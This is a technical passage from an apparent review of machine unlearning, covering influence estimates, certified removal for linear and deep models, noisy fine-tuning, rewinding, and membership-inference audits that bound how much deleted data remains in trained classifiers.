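There is decent evidence that influence estimates can help in deciding where to look first. Koh and colleagues estimated how each crowdworker's contributions to a collection of about 390,000 sentence pairs affected a simple language classifier. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the results of retraining. When they retrained without the most prolific worker's 35,000 examples, the classifier did worse on the test data, which they report as confirming the estimate. Correlations are lower for deep networks, but the 0.5 to 0.6 reported by Wang and colleagues is still better than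 choosing at random. The survey concludes that most estimates offer at best guidance on a record's "possible influence", which is enough for this purpose.

A wrongly high score leads to a computationally demanding check of a harmless record, whereas a wrongly low score means that nobody examines the record. These errors are not spread evenly. Memorised records and records with many copies tend to rank at the bottom, while mislabelled and otherwise abnormal records, whose gradients are large, can rank near the top for every test input. This ranking is partly the reverse of what a privacy request needs, because a memorised record is the one an outsider is most likely to detect.

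Some repairs take little extra work. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescale every gradient to length one before comparing them, which removes the low-loss penalty. The rescaled score no longer estimates how much the model would change, so it is only suitable for ranking. Searching for near-copies before scoring would show which requests the company should treat as a group, and a Newton step for the whole group is more reliable than a sum of separate scores. The company should also retrain for a random sample of the low-scoring requests. If retraining often changes the model's output on those records, the ranking is missing records that influence the model.

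## Turning an influence update into a certificate

For linear models, an influence calculation can become part of a proof. Guo and colleagues' method, certified removal, bounds the error of a Newton step and uses random noise to hide the remaining error.

### Bounding the error of a Newton step

Their method covers models such as logistic regression, whose output depends on a weighted sum of the input's features. Training minimises

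J(θ) = Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + (rn/2)‖θ‖²,

where r is the strength of a ridge penalty on large weights. Let θ̂ be the trained weights, z the record to delete, and v = ∇L(z, θ̂) + rθ̂ that record's share of the gradient. The company takes one Newton step on the retain set,

θ⁻ = θ̂ + H⁻¹v,

where H is the retain set's Hessian at θ̂. If the step landed exactly on the retrained model, the gradient of the retain set's loss there would be zero. Usually a small gradient is left over, and the proof needs an upper bound on its length.

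The ridge penalty makes the loss strongly convex, with curvature of at least r(n − 1) in every direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ therefore divides the length of v by at least r(n − 1). If every record's gradient has length at most C, then v has length at most 2C, because rθ̂ balances the average of the records' gradients at the minimum. So the step has length at most 2C/(r(n − 1)).

A Newton step would leave no gradient at all if the curvature were constant. Guo and colleagues assume that no record's feature vector is longer than 1 and that the second derivative of the loss is γ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most γ times the change in the model's output. The Hessian then changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the length of the step, and the leftover gradient is no longer than

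γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹v‖² ≤ 4γC² / (r²(n − 1)).

For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound is 1/(r²(n − 1)). With 10,001 records and r = 0.01, the bound is 1, a modest improvement because the gradient's norm was at most 2 before the step. With r = 0.001, the bound is 100, fifty times larger than the bound without the step.

Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, γ‖X‖·‖H⁻¹v‖·‖XH⁻¹v‖, from the actual step the company takes. Here X is the matrix of retained records. On images of handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, though still far above the true leftover gradient. With squared loss the curvature never changes, so the leftover gradient is zero and the Newton step deletes the record exactly, as it did with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10.

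### Hiding the leftover gradient

A small leftover gradient does not by itself guarantee removal, because its direction may identify the deleted record. The company has to address this during training, before anyone requests a deletion. It draws a random vector b and adds bᵀθ to the loss, which tilts the loss in a random direction.

Suppose a Newton step later leaves a gradient u on the tilted loss of the retain set. Replacing b with b − u would subtract u from the gradient everywhere, so the unlearned weights exactly minimize the retain set's loss tilted by b − u. A company that never had the record and drew b − u would have released the same weights. Because the loss is strongly convex, each tilt leads to exactly one model, so an observer of the weights can only compare how likely the draws b and b − u were. If u has length at most β, and the probability density of b changes by at most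 a factor e^ε over a distance β, then the probabilities of the two histories, unlearning the record and never having had it, differ by at most that factor.

Drawing b from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = cβ/ε gives (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, σ has to be about 4.4 times β. A distribution with heavier tails achieves δ = 0.

The company cannot change σ after training, so σε/c is a fixed budget for all the leftover gradients. It adds up the bounds on these gradients as requests arrive and retrains when the total exceeds the budget. Deleting m records one at a time uses at most m times the worst-case bound for one record, but deleting them in a single step multiplies that bound by about m², because the company computes the Hessian only once. In the example of the ten identical records, a company that took a Newton step after each request, instead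 of ignoring each small score, would end at 0, the same as retraining.

### Certified removal in practice

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Input to the linear model | Training time | Removal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | Raw images | 15.6 s | 0.04 s |
| Classifying scenes (LSUN) | Features from a network trained on public images | 124 s | 0.48 s |
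| Judging film reviews (SST) | Features from a public language model | 61.5 s | 0.07 s |
| Reading house numbers (SVHN) | Features from a differentially private network | 1.5 h | 0.27 s |

On the scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% when the model had to support more than 10,000 removals before retraining, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Stronger regularisation and more noise each let a model support more removals but lowered its accuracy. Removing an oddly shaped digit took a much larger update than removing a typical one, so unusual records, which most need deleting, use up the budget fastest.

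In the scene and review tasks, the certificate covers only the last, linear layer. That is enough if the feature network was not trained on the deleted record. If it was, one remedy is to train the feature network with differential privacy and add its ε and δ to those of the linear layer. On the house numbers, at ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, while a fully private network reached 22.7%. A private model needs no unlearning because it never depended much on any one record, but privacy is a stricter requirement than deletion. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works by looking up the most similar stored record, is not private, yet erasing a record's row deletes it perfectly.

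### The cost of adding noise to the weights

Sekhari and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, also use a Newton step on a convex loss, but they add the noise to the weights after the step. This makes the cost easier to calculate. If the updated weights lie within a distance Δ of the retrained ones, the standard Gaussian mechanism adds independent noise to every weight with standard deviation

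σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

If Δ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.85 and σ is about 0.097. In a network with 11 million weights, roughly the size of the image classifier ResNet-18, the noise vector has a length of about 0.097 × √11,000,000, or 320, which is 32,000 times the error it hides. If the weights had a typical size of 0.02, the weight vector would have a length of only 66.

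In the direction of the actual error, the noise is only about ten times as large as the error bound. But the company knows a bound on the error's length and not its direction, so it has to add equally strong noise in all 11 million directions. Borja Balle and Yu-Xiang Wang's exact version of the calculation lowers σ to about 0.07 and the length of the noise vector to about 230. To bring that length down to 1 with the standard formula, the company would need an error bound of about 0.00003.

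With a convex loss, taking more steps can turn an influence update into a certificate. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) analyses repeated Newton steps for linear models with logistic and similar losses. The method converges even when the original and retrained weights are far apart, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. It also adapts the noise to the data, adding less in directions where the retained records tightly constrain the weights.

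Even linear models can violate the usual assumptions when they have about as many weights as records. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows this for ridge regression. Some earlier proofs require the curvature of every record's loss to be neither very small nor very large. In this setting, limiting the largest curvature leaves each record's smallest curvature at 2r/n, where r now denotes the penalty on the whole dataset and n is the number of records. This smallest curvature shrinks towards zero as n grows.

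Pandey and colleagues prove that one noisy Newton step is still enough, although an earlier analysis had concluded that even a single deletion needs two steps. They attribute the difference to how each analysis defines success. Their definition suits Gaussian noise because it compares two bell curves, as Panda and colleagues do in their measure of influence. Under the earlier definition, the company must add disproportionately large noise. Pandey and colleagues' guarantee holds for most datasets but not all, and it requires the number of deletions to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of records, which is about 32 for a million records.

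### Why the proof fails for deep networks

The main difficulty is that when a loss has several minima, a zero gradient doesn't show that an update reached the same one as retraining. In the two-basin example, the gradient of the retain set's loss is zero both at 0.946, where repeated Newton steps converge, and at −1.047, where retraining ends. In Guo and colleagues' proof, a zero leftover gradient does mean that the deletion was exact, because the gradient vanishes at only one point.

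The other assumptions fail too. The loss is not strongly convex, since its curvature is zero or negative in some directions. The Lipschitz constants are also unknown. For logistic regression we can derive γ = 1/4 by hand, but no such formula exists for a typical deep network. If the network contains ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, its gradient can jump, in which case no finite constant exists.

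Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, try to repair the Newton step with damping and a limit on the size of the weights. Their update is

θ⁻ = θ̂ − (H + λI)⁻¹∇R₋(θ̂),

where R₋ is the average loss on the retain set and H is its Hessian. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) presents this damped step as the nonconvex counterpart of Guo and colleagues' update.

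The theorem behind it assumes that the original and retrained weights are the exact global minimisers of their losses among all weight vectors no longer than C. It assumes that each record's loss has an M-Lipschitz Hessian, so that moving the weights by some distance changes the Hessian by at most M times that distance. And it requires λ to exceed the largest curvature of H in absolute value. The distance between the updated and retrained weights is then at most

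2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λₘᵢₙ),

where λₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, meaning its lowest curvature in any direction. A second theorem, for the version that uses LiSSA, also assumes that each record's gradient is L-Lipschitz, and it adds another term to the bound. A further result covers training that stops early, provided that the leftover gradients of both models have a known bound.

The theorem holds without convexity, but its bound is then of little use. If H has any direction of zero or negative curvature, λₘᵢₙ is at most zero, so the fraction multiplying 2C is at least 1 and the bound is at least 2C. But any two weight vectors of length at most C are within 2C of each other, so the company would have had an equally good or better bound if it had left the model unchanged.

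Zhang and colleagues' own measurements on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this:

| λ | Bound on the distance to the retrained weights | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

They read the table as evidence that damping tightens the bound sharply and reduces the actual error slightly. But a λ of 10,000 makes the step so short that the model barely moves, so 26.17 must be close to the distance between the original and retrained weights. The less damped steps brought the model no closer to the retrained weights. On the deleted images, the certified network also scored closer to the original than to the retrained one. The original scored 88.0%, the certified network 87.8% and the retrained one 82.7%, although the scores varied by three or four points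 between seeds. On handwritten digits, the certified model did come closer to the retrained one.

A bound of 43.8 also requires a lot of noise, with a standard deviation of about 98 for every weight at ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. In their study of the trade-off with accuracy, Zhang and colleagues fix ε at 1,000 in one experiment and δ at 0.1 in the other, and they acknowledge that the budgets cannot be very small if the model is to remain useful. At ε = 1,000, the factor e^ε has 435 digits, which puts no practical limit on what an observer may conclude. Zhang and colleagues also treat L and M as adjustable settings because finding true upper bounds is intractable, and they note that this makes the certified level imprecise. Because L and M are guesses, the resulting ε only predicts the level of protection and cannot certify it.

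*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024), which replaces the Hessian with quantities saved during training, has a similar gap between convex and deep models in its experimental settings. It uses ε = 1 and δ = 0.001 for logistic regression but ε = 100 and δ = 0.1 for a convolutional network.

### Noisy fine-tuning

A guarantee for a deep network need not depend on an accurate influence calculation. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) first shrink the trained weights to length at most C₀. They then train for T further steps on the retain set, clipping each gradient to length at most C₁ and adding Gaussian noise after every step.

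To see why this works, imagine running the same procedure from a model that never saw the forget set. After the initial shrinking, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs use only retained records, and the clipped gradients can push them apart by no more than 2ηC₁ per step, where η is the step size. Each dose of noise hides part of the remaining difference. The argument uses no property of the loss, so it covers networks with many minima and with kinks. Without weight decay, (ε, δ)-unlearning requires noise in each step with variance

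σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T).

More steps spread the initial difference over more additions of noise, but they also give the gradients more chances to differ. The best number of steps is T = C₀/(ηC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and η = 0.01, that is 200 steps, each with about a seventh of the noise that a single addition would need at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Another version clips the weights after each step instead of clipping the gradients. Each step then multiplies δ by a factor below 1 and leaves ε unchanged.

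Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, far stricter levels than those of the Newton-based experiments. The forget set was a random tenth of the data. Once the procedure had met the guarantee, they continued with ordinary training on the retain set, which uses no deleted data and so cannot weaken it. For a network with 20,000 weights on CIFAR-10, these are the passes over the data needed to reach a given accuracy:

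| Accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Gradient clipping | Weight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings shrink as the target accuracy rises, and 50% is a low accuracy for this task. In a larger test, Koloskova and colleagues put a small three-layer network on top of public ResNet-18 features and unlearned only that part. On CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, while retraining took 34. A differentially private version never exceeded 20%, even with ε = 50, because protecting a whole group of records takes much more noise than protecting one.

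It is unclear how much of the original model survives the procedure. In one run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, weight decay halves the weights at every step. After 30 steps, the original weights' direct contribution has shrunk to about one billionth of its initial size, and accuracy has dropped almost to zero. Ordinary training then overtakes retraining within about one pass over the data, which they take as evidence that useful information remains. That information could have survived through the gradients, which depend on the current weights at each step. But the procedure might also produce a good starting point for training, and running it from random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

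Koloskova and colleagues expect the method to become harder to use as networks grow because, as in the calculation with 11 million weights, noise in every direction harms the model more when there are more directions.

### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Another approach, *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024), reloads the weights from K steps before the end of a run of T steps, trains for K steps on the retain set alone, and adds noise to the result. If the company didn't save those weights, it can reconstruct them by solving for the weights at each earlier step in turn, as long as the step size was small enough.

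The proof compares this with a full run on the retain set from the same initial weights. It assumes that every record's loss has an L-Lipschitz gradient no longer than G, and that training uses gradient descent on all the records at every step. It does not assume convexity. For m deleted records and ε of at most 1, the required noise is

σ = (2mG / (nLε)) · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), with

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K.

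The bracketed term bounds how far the two runs can drift apart before the rewind point. The last factor bounds how much that gap can grow afterwards, when both runs train on the same data. If K = T, the bracketed term is zero and the procedure is ordinary retraining without noise.

Both factors grow exponentially, so partial rewinding is much less effective in theory than it sounds. With 1,000 steps, ηL = 0.01 and a forget set of 1% of the data, rewinding halfway lowers the required noise by less than 6%. Rewinding 99% of the way lowers it by 91%, but saves the company only 1% of the computation needed for retraining. A smaller step size or a smoother loss gives a better trade-off between noise and computation, but Koloskova and colleagues object that the exponential dependence can make the required noise too large to be practical.

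Mu and Klabjan removed all the records of 1% to 2% of the people in two datasets, which is closer to real requests than deleting random rows. One network predicted the length of hospital stays, and the other, a ResNet-18, classified faces of celebrities by gender. These are the results for the faces, measured by AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one):

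| Model | Share of training repeated | Test data | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Rewound | 7–10% | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Rewound | 36–37% | 0.953 | 0.927 |
| Rewound | 74% | 0.953 | 0.900 |
| Retrained without noise | 100% | 0.984 | 0.946 |

Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop on the forget set as better unlearning. Under the retraining claim, the target is 0.946, and all three rewound models fall below it. Some of that drop is probably damage from the noise, since test performance also fell. On the hospital data, rewinding gave nearly the same results as retraining.

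The certificate behind these figures is weaker than the one the theorem provides. Mu and Klabjan used a fixed noise of 0.01 per weight for this comparison instead of calculating it from a chosen ε. They also trained on large batches rather than all the data at once, and estimated L and G from samples. The theorem needs upper bounds on L and G, but the largest value in a sample can be lower than the true maximum.

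### Which model the certificate compares with

The usual definition requires the unlearned model to be hard to distinguish from a retrained one. Koloskova and colleagues use a more flexible definition, which requires only that the unlearned model be hard to distinguish from the output of some reference algorithm that never sees the forget set. The reference can be ordinary retraining, A(D∖F), or retraining followed by the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete, U(A(D∖F), ∅). Koloskova and colleagues use the second, as do Zhang and colleagues and Doikov and Koloskova. Nobody has to run the reference, since it appears only in the proof.

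This choice preserves the privacy argument. If the reference never used the record and the released model is nearly indistinguishable from the reference's output, an observer learns little about the record. But the definition no longer requires a useful model. A procedure that replaces the model with random weights fails when compared with ordinary retraining, but it satisfies this definition with ε = 0 because it also returns random weights when run on a retrained model. A certificate of this kind therefore needs separate evidence of accuracy, and Doikov and Koloskova also require the model to be close to the retrained minimum.

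With a reference that includes noise, an unlearned model can also reveal that a deletion took place, though not whose record it was. This happens if a company adds noise only when someone requests a deletion, which makes the model unusually noisy. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding the random tilt during the original training, and Mu and Klabjan add noise to the original model as well as to the unlearned one. In both cases the reference is noisy training on the retain set, which produces a less accurate model than the training a company would otherwise choose.

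Rewind-to-delete also fixes the reference's initial weights to those of the original run. This doesn't make the proof less general, because if the inequalities hold for every choice of initial weights, they also hold for the average over random choices.

When the reference is ordinary retraining, the certificate also covers untested properties, because the (ε, δ) inequalities apply to every set of models. The survey *SoK*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, uses such a guarantee to bound how much forgotten knowledge an attacker could recover by slightly changing the weights.

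Some proofs use a criterion other than comparing distributions. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) study a single step that raises the loss on the deleted record. Long training on certain losses drives a network towards weights that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for separating the classes by a wide margin, which are a set of equations and inequalities. Melamed et al. prove that a step of the right size brings the weights close to satisfying the same conditions for the retain set, provided that the records have similar lengths and point in nearly perpendicular directions.

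For a linear model the solution is unique, so the result lies close to the retrained model. A two-layer network can have several solutions, and the step may lead to a different one than retraining would. Melamed and colleagues describe their criterion as a necessary condition for successful unlearning. The criterion involves no noise and gives no ε, so a small difference in the weights could still reveal the record.

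A bound can also apply to a model's outputs instead of its weights. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-odds a model gives to a record's correct label, which vary from run to run. It measures how far the distribution of these log-odds after unlearning differs from the distribution after retraining, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The paper's method, SALA, adds to an existing unlearning procedure a term that pulls each record's log-odds towards their retrained distribution, and stops when most records lie within a set band. It estimates the retrained distributions during one specially arranged training run.

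They assume that the scores follow a bell curve, that the company knows each target distribution exactly, and that a particular correlation is zero. Under these assumptions, the average non-overlap is at most about 0.10. They measured about 0.11 and describe this as a match, but exceeding the bound suggests that the assumptions do not hold exactly, unless the difference is measurement error.

The theorem requires each record to fall inside its band in, say, 95% of runs, but the stopping rule checks only that 95% of the records fall inside their bands in one run. A memorised record could therefore fall outside its band in every run, and the procedure could still stop. Even if the bound held for every record, a non-overlap of 0.10 corresponds to ε = 0 and δ = 0.10 for that one score, which allows a complete failure in one run out of ten.

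## Testing a released model for remaining influence

Someone who can run a company's training and unlearning code can look for remaining influence by repeating the procedure many times, with and without certain records, and checking whether they can tell from the finished models which records went in. This test doesn't rely on an influence estimate or on the assumptions behind a certificate.

### Testing one record at a time

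In the basic test, a tester receives an unlearned model and a record, and guesses whether the model was trained on the record and then unlearned it, or was never trained on it. The two cases are equally likely. After perfect unlearning, no tester could guess correctly more than half the time on average.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result depends heavily on whether the tester uses one rule for every record or a separate rule for each. Suppose that models which never saw photograph A give its correct label log-odds of about 2, and that unlearning lowers this too far, to 0. Models that never saw photograph B give its correct label log-odds of 0, but unlearning stops too early and leaves the value at 2. Taken together, the two photographs have the same pair of values, 0 and 2, whether they were unlearned or never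 seen, so a single rule does no better than chance. But if the values vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, a tester who knows what to expect for each photograph can use a separate rule for each and be right 98% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues' test, U-LiRA, is a likelihood-ratio test of the second kind. For each record, the tester trains many models with the record and unlearns it, and trains many others without it. The tester then fits one bell curve to the record's log-odds in the first group and another to those in the second. If the curves have heights N₁(s) and N₀(s) at the log-odds s that the model under test gives, the probability that this model once learned the record is

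N₁(s) / (N₁(s) + N₀(s)).

The tester guesses "forgotten" if the probability exceeds one half. Perfect unlearning would make the two curves identical, so the probability would be one half for every model.

This takes a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier. That produced 10,240 unlearned models per method, half for fitting the curves and half for testing. Each curve used 128 models. Because each classifier was trained without half of the images, they could use the same 256 classifiers for all 5,000 images in the tested class.

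Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two most effective unlearning methods, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which could be mistaken for near-complete forgetting. U-LiRA generally did better, even though the single-rule attack had the advantage of learning its rule from the model under test. The two methods also made more than half of the retained images easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to records being forgotten at different rates, so no single stopping point suits them all. Their simple attempt to choose a stopping point for each record did not help.

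### Why a ruined model can pass

Georgiev and colleagues observed that a classifier giving random answers can pass U-LiRA. Whether it does depends on which models the test uses for comparison. The algorithm that Hayes and colleagues published compares unlearned models with retrained ones, and would easily detect random weights. In their experiments, however, the "unseen" curve also comes from unlearned models, but with other records in the forget set. If unlearning ruins every model, it ruins both groups equally, so the test cannot tell them apart. Certificates whose reference algorithm includes the unlearning step have the same loophole. Hayes and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding runs that fail the unlearning method's own success criteria.

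Georgiev and colleagues close the loophole with the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct label over the others. For one input x,

KLoM(x) = KL(margins from retrained models ‖ margins from unlearned models).

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, it is d²/(2σ²). If retrained models give an image a margin of about 4 and ruined models a margin of about 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, KLoM is 8. Georgiev and colleagues compute it for forgotten, retained and validation inputs and report the 95th percentile of each group, so the results also show damage to records that nobody asked to delete.

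KLoM's definition doesn't set the number of models, but using too few makes perfect unlearning look imperfect. If the tester fits bell curves to 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, two identical distributions will score about 0.02 on average. With ten models on each side, they will score about 0.27. The retrained models must also omit exactly the forget set, so each new forget set needs its own retrained models. Since a company could release one of these instead of an unlearned model, KLoM is more useful for choosing an unlearning method on trial forget sets than for settling a particular request.

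A low KLoM score can also hide rare failures. The first section's procedure, which skips retraining one time in a hundred, scores at most 0.01 on every input. The score is not an ε, although Georgiev and colleagues note that a related measure, the Rényi divergence, converts into an (ε, δ) bound.

### From correct guesses to a lower bound on ε

Sarmasarkar and colleagues published an audit in July 2026 that converts an auditor's correct guesses about the training data into a lower bound on ε. For CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 of 45,000 training images as candidates for deletion. In each run, they picked a random half of the candidates, trained a small convolutional network on that half and the other 40,500 images, and then unlearned the half. The auditor received the unlearned model and guessed which candidates had been in the training data.

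The auditor first makes 50 practice runs with known answers and fits two bell curves for each candidate image, one for "included" and one for "left out", as in U-LiRA. In each of ten test runs, the auditor then ranks the images by how much better the "included" curve fits than the "left out" curve. The auditor guesses "included" for the top 1,500 and "left out" for the bottom 1,500, and makes no guess about the rest. Skipping the doubtful images often raises the final bound because wrong guesses weaken the evidence from right ones. The auditor can also put several images in a batch and guess about whole batches.

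The conversion assumes δ = 0. Under a claim of ε, the models from any chosen half are within a factor e^ε of a reference that never used the candidates. The models from any two halves are therefore within a factor e^(2ε) of each other. If there are m batches and M ways to choose half of them, all equally likely, Bayes' rule limits the probability of any particular half, given the model, to

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1).

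Multiplying this by the number of halves that agree with at least v of the guesses gives an upper limit on the chance of v correct guesses. If the auditor guesses so well that this limit is below 5%, the claimed ε is too small. The reported lower bound is the largest ε that the results rule out this way.

With six batches, for example, M is 20. If the auditor identifies all six correctly in each of ten runs, the claim survives only if

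(e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19))¹⁰ ≥ 0.05,

which requires ε to be at least 2.0.

With many batches, the same calculation gives a convenient approximation. If the auditor makes r guesses in each of ten runs and a share q of them is right, the bound is about

½ [r (ln 2 − H(q)) − 0.3], where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The bound grows with the number of guesses as well as with their accuracy, so a large ε can come from many weak clues.

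### What the audit found

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the CIFAR-100 network with two kinds of forget set. In the uniform split, the candidates are a random sample, and in the adversarial split, they come from mostly different classes than the retained images. They also audited a small language model trained on the lines of 300 Shakespeare roles, where the auditor made 100 guesses per run about 400 chunks of text. The table gives the lower bounds on ε and the share of correct guesses each implies under the approximation above.

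| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, adversarial | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 (71%) | 10 (56%) | 4.18 (70%) |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 (66%) | 86 (67%) | 0.17 (56%) |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 (66%) | 84 (67%) | 16.06 (88%) |

The gradient-ascent runs also ended with fine-tuning on the retain set. A fourth method, which alternates ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, gave bounds near 100 on the uniform split. On the adversarial split, its bound rose from 0 to 18 and then to 66 as the ascent steps became less frequent.

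Sarmasarkar and colleagues suggest that the uniform split usually gives higher bounds because the deleted images resemble retained ones, which may help some of what the model memorised to survive. The bounds aren't comparable between datasets. The shares in brackets show that the Hessian-based update exposed the included records about equally well on CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare, but one bound is 34 times the other because the auditor made 30 times as many guesses. For a single image, 71% accuracy would imply an ε of less than 1. The bound of 142.5 is still legitimate, since the definition covers the whole forget set at once, but it doesn't mean an observer could be nearly certain about any one person's record.

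### What the Hessian result refutes

The audited Hessian method is the damped Newton step by Zhang and colleagues. As the previous section explained, the theorem behind its guarantee holds without a convex loss. The theorem's conditions include damping larger than the Hessian's largest curvature and noise matched to the error bound. Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead write that the guarantee requires convexity, and they present the 142.5 as the result of violating that assumption.

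The audited run probably violated both conditions. Its damping was 0.0005, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a largest curvature of about 12 on a small network for handwritten digits and used damping of 200 for their CIFAR-10 network. The audit used the same noise as that CIFAR-10 network, a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, but this is far too little for a meaningful certificate. Even with the smallest error bound they list, 43.8, their noise formula gives an ε of about 98,000 at δ = 0.1. They report ε between 100 and 5,000 for their experiments, with δ of at least 0.1.

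The audit could not have refuted such a claim anyway, because it assumes δ = 0. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0 for any ε, because the ratio between the two distributions' densities grows without limit in the tails. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive a version of the test for positive δ, but with 3,000 guesses it is useless even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The result is therefore strong evidence that this configuration left a lot of influence behind, but weak evidence against the theorem. A simpler comparison also supports the conclusion that influence remained. After unlearning, the network classified 67% of the deleted images correctly but only 51% of the test images, whereas a retrained network should do about equally well on both if the split is uniform. Increasing the noise to 0.005 lowered the bound to 28.5 and test accuracy to 42%. At 0.01, the bound fell to 0.20 and test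 accuracy to 19%.

Zhang and colleagues had run their own membership test, with one attack model for all records. On CIFAR-10 it was right 78.0% of the time against their unlearned network and 79.8% against a retrained one, which made unlearning look slightly more private than retraining. The attack probably succeeded so often against retraining because this type of attack also uses the original model, and the difference between the two versions can reveal a deletion. The audit used a different network, data and damping, so the two results don't conflict directly. But the contrast between them is expected if Hayes and colleagues are right about single-rule tests.

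### Why passing proves little

Model clipping is a version of Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning that limits the length of the weight vector after each step. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited it, they found a lower bound on ε near 0 at every setting, including one with a nominal ε of 100,000. An ε that large is not evidence of deletion, so either the audit was too weak to find the remaining influence or the method removed far more than its certificate guarantees.

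For certified methods, the auditor grouped the images into six batches of 750, because the added noise makes smaller batches too hard to tell apart. With six batches and 100 test runs, even perfect guesses would give a bound on ε of only 3.2, so the audit could not distinguish an ε of 4 from one of 100,000.

In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' results for gradient ascent, which has no certificate, the bound depends strongly on the batch size. The last column gives the bound that perfect guesses would have produced, calculated from their formula.

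| Images per batch | Batches | Highest bound found | Bound from perfect guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 | 693 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 | 121 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

With 100 images per batch, the bound equals the maximum, so the auditor must have made 40 correct guesses out of 40 in every test run. The unlearning had obviously failed, yet the bound was less than a sixth of the one for single images. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a sharp separation between certified and uncertified methods, but some of it comes from auditing the uncertified methods one image at a time and the certified ones in batches of 750. Comparing both groups at the same batch size would be fairer, although the noise in the certified methods may well make them harder to audit at any size.

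The other certified method, rewind-to-delete, also received small bounds. Its proof requires gradient descent on all the data at every step, and the network trained this way reached only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100. A model that has learned so little contains little information about its training data, so the result may not carry over to a useful network.

An uncertified method can also come close to passing. Gradient ascent received a bound of 0.17 on Shakespeare but about 80 on CIFAR-100, so a low bound on one dataset is weak evidence of how the same method performs on another. Even the Shakespeare result rules out exact unlearning at the audit's 95% confidence level, as does any bound above zero. About 56% of 1,000 guesses were right, too many to attribute to luck.

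### How much of the gap is slack

A certified ε can exceed an audited one because the certificate is too cautious or because the audit is too weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran convex experiments that can separate these two causes. The models have so few weights that the auditor can fit bell curves directly to the weights and draw 200,000 test samples from those curves. The researchers also use the definition that compares unlearning with the same procedure on an empty forget set, so they don't need to halve the bound.

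One experiment uses output perturbation, which limits the length of a linear regression's weights and adds noise. The other applies Sekhari and colleagues' noisy Newton step to a model with one weight and a cubic loss. The noise levels in both match a δ of 0.01, and the auditor's error rates show how far apart the two groups of models were. These figures are enough to calculate the ε that the noise provided in each experiment:

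| Mechanism | Certified ε | ε from the actual shift and noise | Audited lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | 10 | About 10 | 2.5 |
| Noisy Newton step | 100 | About 9 | 2.3 |

For output perturbation, the data moved the weights about as far as the proved bound, so the certificate was nearly exact and the whole difference between 10 and 2.5 comes from the audit's weakness. For the Newton step, the data moved the weights only 22% as far as the bound. The loose bound explains the difference between 100 and 9, and the audit's weakness explains the rest.

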